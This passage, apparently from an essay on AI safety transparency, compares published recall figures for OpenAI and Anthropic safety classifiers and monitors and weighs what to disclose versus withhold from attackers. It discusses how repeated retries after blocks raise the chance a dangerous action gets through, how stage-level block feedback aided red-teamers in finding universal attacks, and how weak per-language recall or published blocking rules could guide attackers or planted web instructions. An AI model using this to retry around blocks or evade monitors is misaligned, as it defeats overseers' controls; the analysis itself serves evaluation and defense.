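These cases suggest the questions a reader needs answered about any recall figure. The table applies them to three of the published results.

| | OpenAI's topic classifier | OpenAI's reasoning monitor | Anthropic's action classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% | 83% |
| Unit | Prompts and replies | Prompts and replies | Actions |
| Source of items | Representation of production traffic | Past misses and borderline cases | Actions that employees noticed |
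| Labels | Synthetic | Biology experts | Employees' refusals and later flags |
| Threshold | Chosen for a recall of at least 95% | Not stated | First stage told to favour blocking |
| False positive rate | Not stated | Not stated | 0.4% |
| Sample size | Not stated | Not stated | 52 |
| Interval | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date or version | July 2025 | July 2025 | Runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
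| Effect of a flag | Sends the text to the monitor | Blocks the text | Blocks the action, but the assistant may try another |

The miss rate in the last row is per action, and it could be very different from the miss rate per session. When auto mode blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way to finish the task, and the system asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row. If an assistant kept trying to reach the same dangerous result, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that one succeeds before the third block would be 43%. Real attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic tells the assistant not to work around a block.

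The missing false positive rate can't be calculated from the monitor's precision of 64.7% alone, because it also depends on the number of harmless texts. At that precision, the monitor raises about 55 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. Those 55 false alarms would be a false positive rate of 55% if there were 100 harmless texts, and 0.55% if there were 10,000.

Readers also need to know who or what supplied the labels. If another model supplied them, as in Anthropic's self-assessment study, the figure measures agreement between two models, which may differ from recall.

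A developer can report all of this in two sentences, as in this invented example: "In October 2026, version 3 of the filter blocked 372 of 400 dangerous conversations that red-teamers had written and two biologists had labelled (93%, 95% interval 90% to 95%). At the same threshold it blocked 0.2% of 50,000 ordinary conversations, and we counted as misses 11 dangerous conversations that went to human reviewers."

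Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş go further. In a ten-item checklist, they ask developers to publish the classifier's decision on each test item, the score behind it and the threshold applied. They also ask for results on each source of test items and a check for duplicates. They argue that developers already have most of this information, so the main work is publishing it.

### What to keep from attackers

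A serious argument against publishing everything is that some details could help attackers. OpenAI gives this concern in its card, where it describes the safeguards section as a summary of an internal report that contains such details. Tests reported in the ChatGPT agent card support the concern. The UK AI Security Institute received the monitors' written reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, and over four rounds of testing it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says the extra information made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for malicious users.

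In private red-teaming of Astra, OpenAI told testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked a message, and it says this let them look for weak points far more systematically. The exercises had no comparison group without this information, so they do not show how much it helped. But an attacker who knows which stage blocked a message has a clear reason to change the part that stage reads.

This is a good reason to withhold the exact policy text, examples of missed messages, and the results of each stage on individual attacks. Developers can still publish the sample size, the interval, the date, who labelled the items, and whether referrals count without showing an attacker which wording will work. Readers don't need the threshold's numerical value if they know the false positive rate it produces.

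Readers need recall figures for each category because a good average can hide poor performance on the most serious harms. But if a developer announced that its filter catches 95% of dangerous requests in English and 30% in another named language, attackers would know which language to use. A developer could publish recall for broad categories of harm and give the finer breakdown to outside testers, as OpenAI did with its policy text. Readers would then depend on those testers being free to publish unfavourable findings.

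Even a single overall recall figure could help attackers choose the service with the weakest filter. A developer might withhold the figure for that reason or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate for auto mode, explained what caused most of the misses, and lets users print the full list of default blocking rules. This was probably less risky than disclosing the same details about a weapons filter, because auto mode mainly guards against an overeager assistant. But someone who plants malicious instructions on a web page could also study the list.
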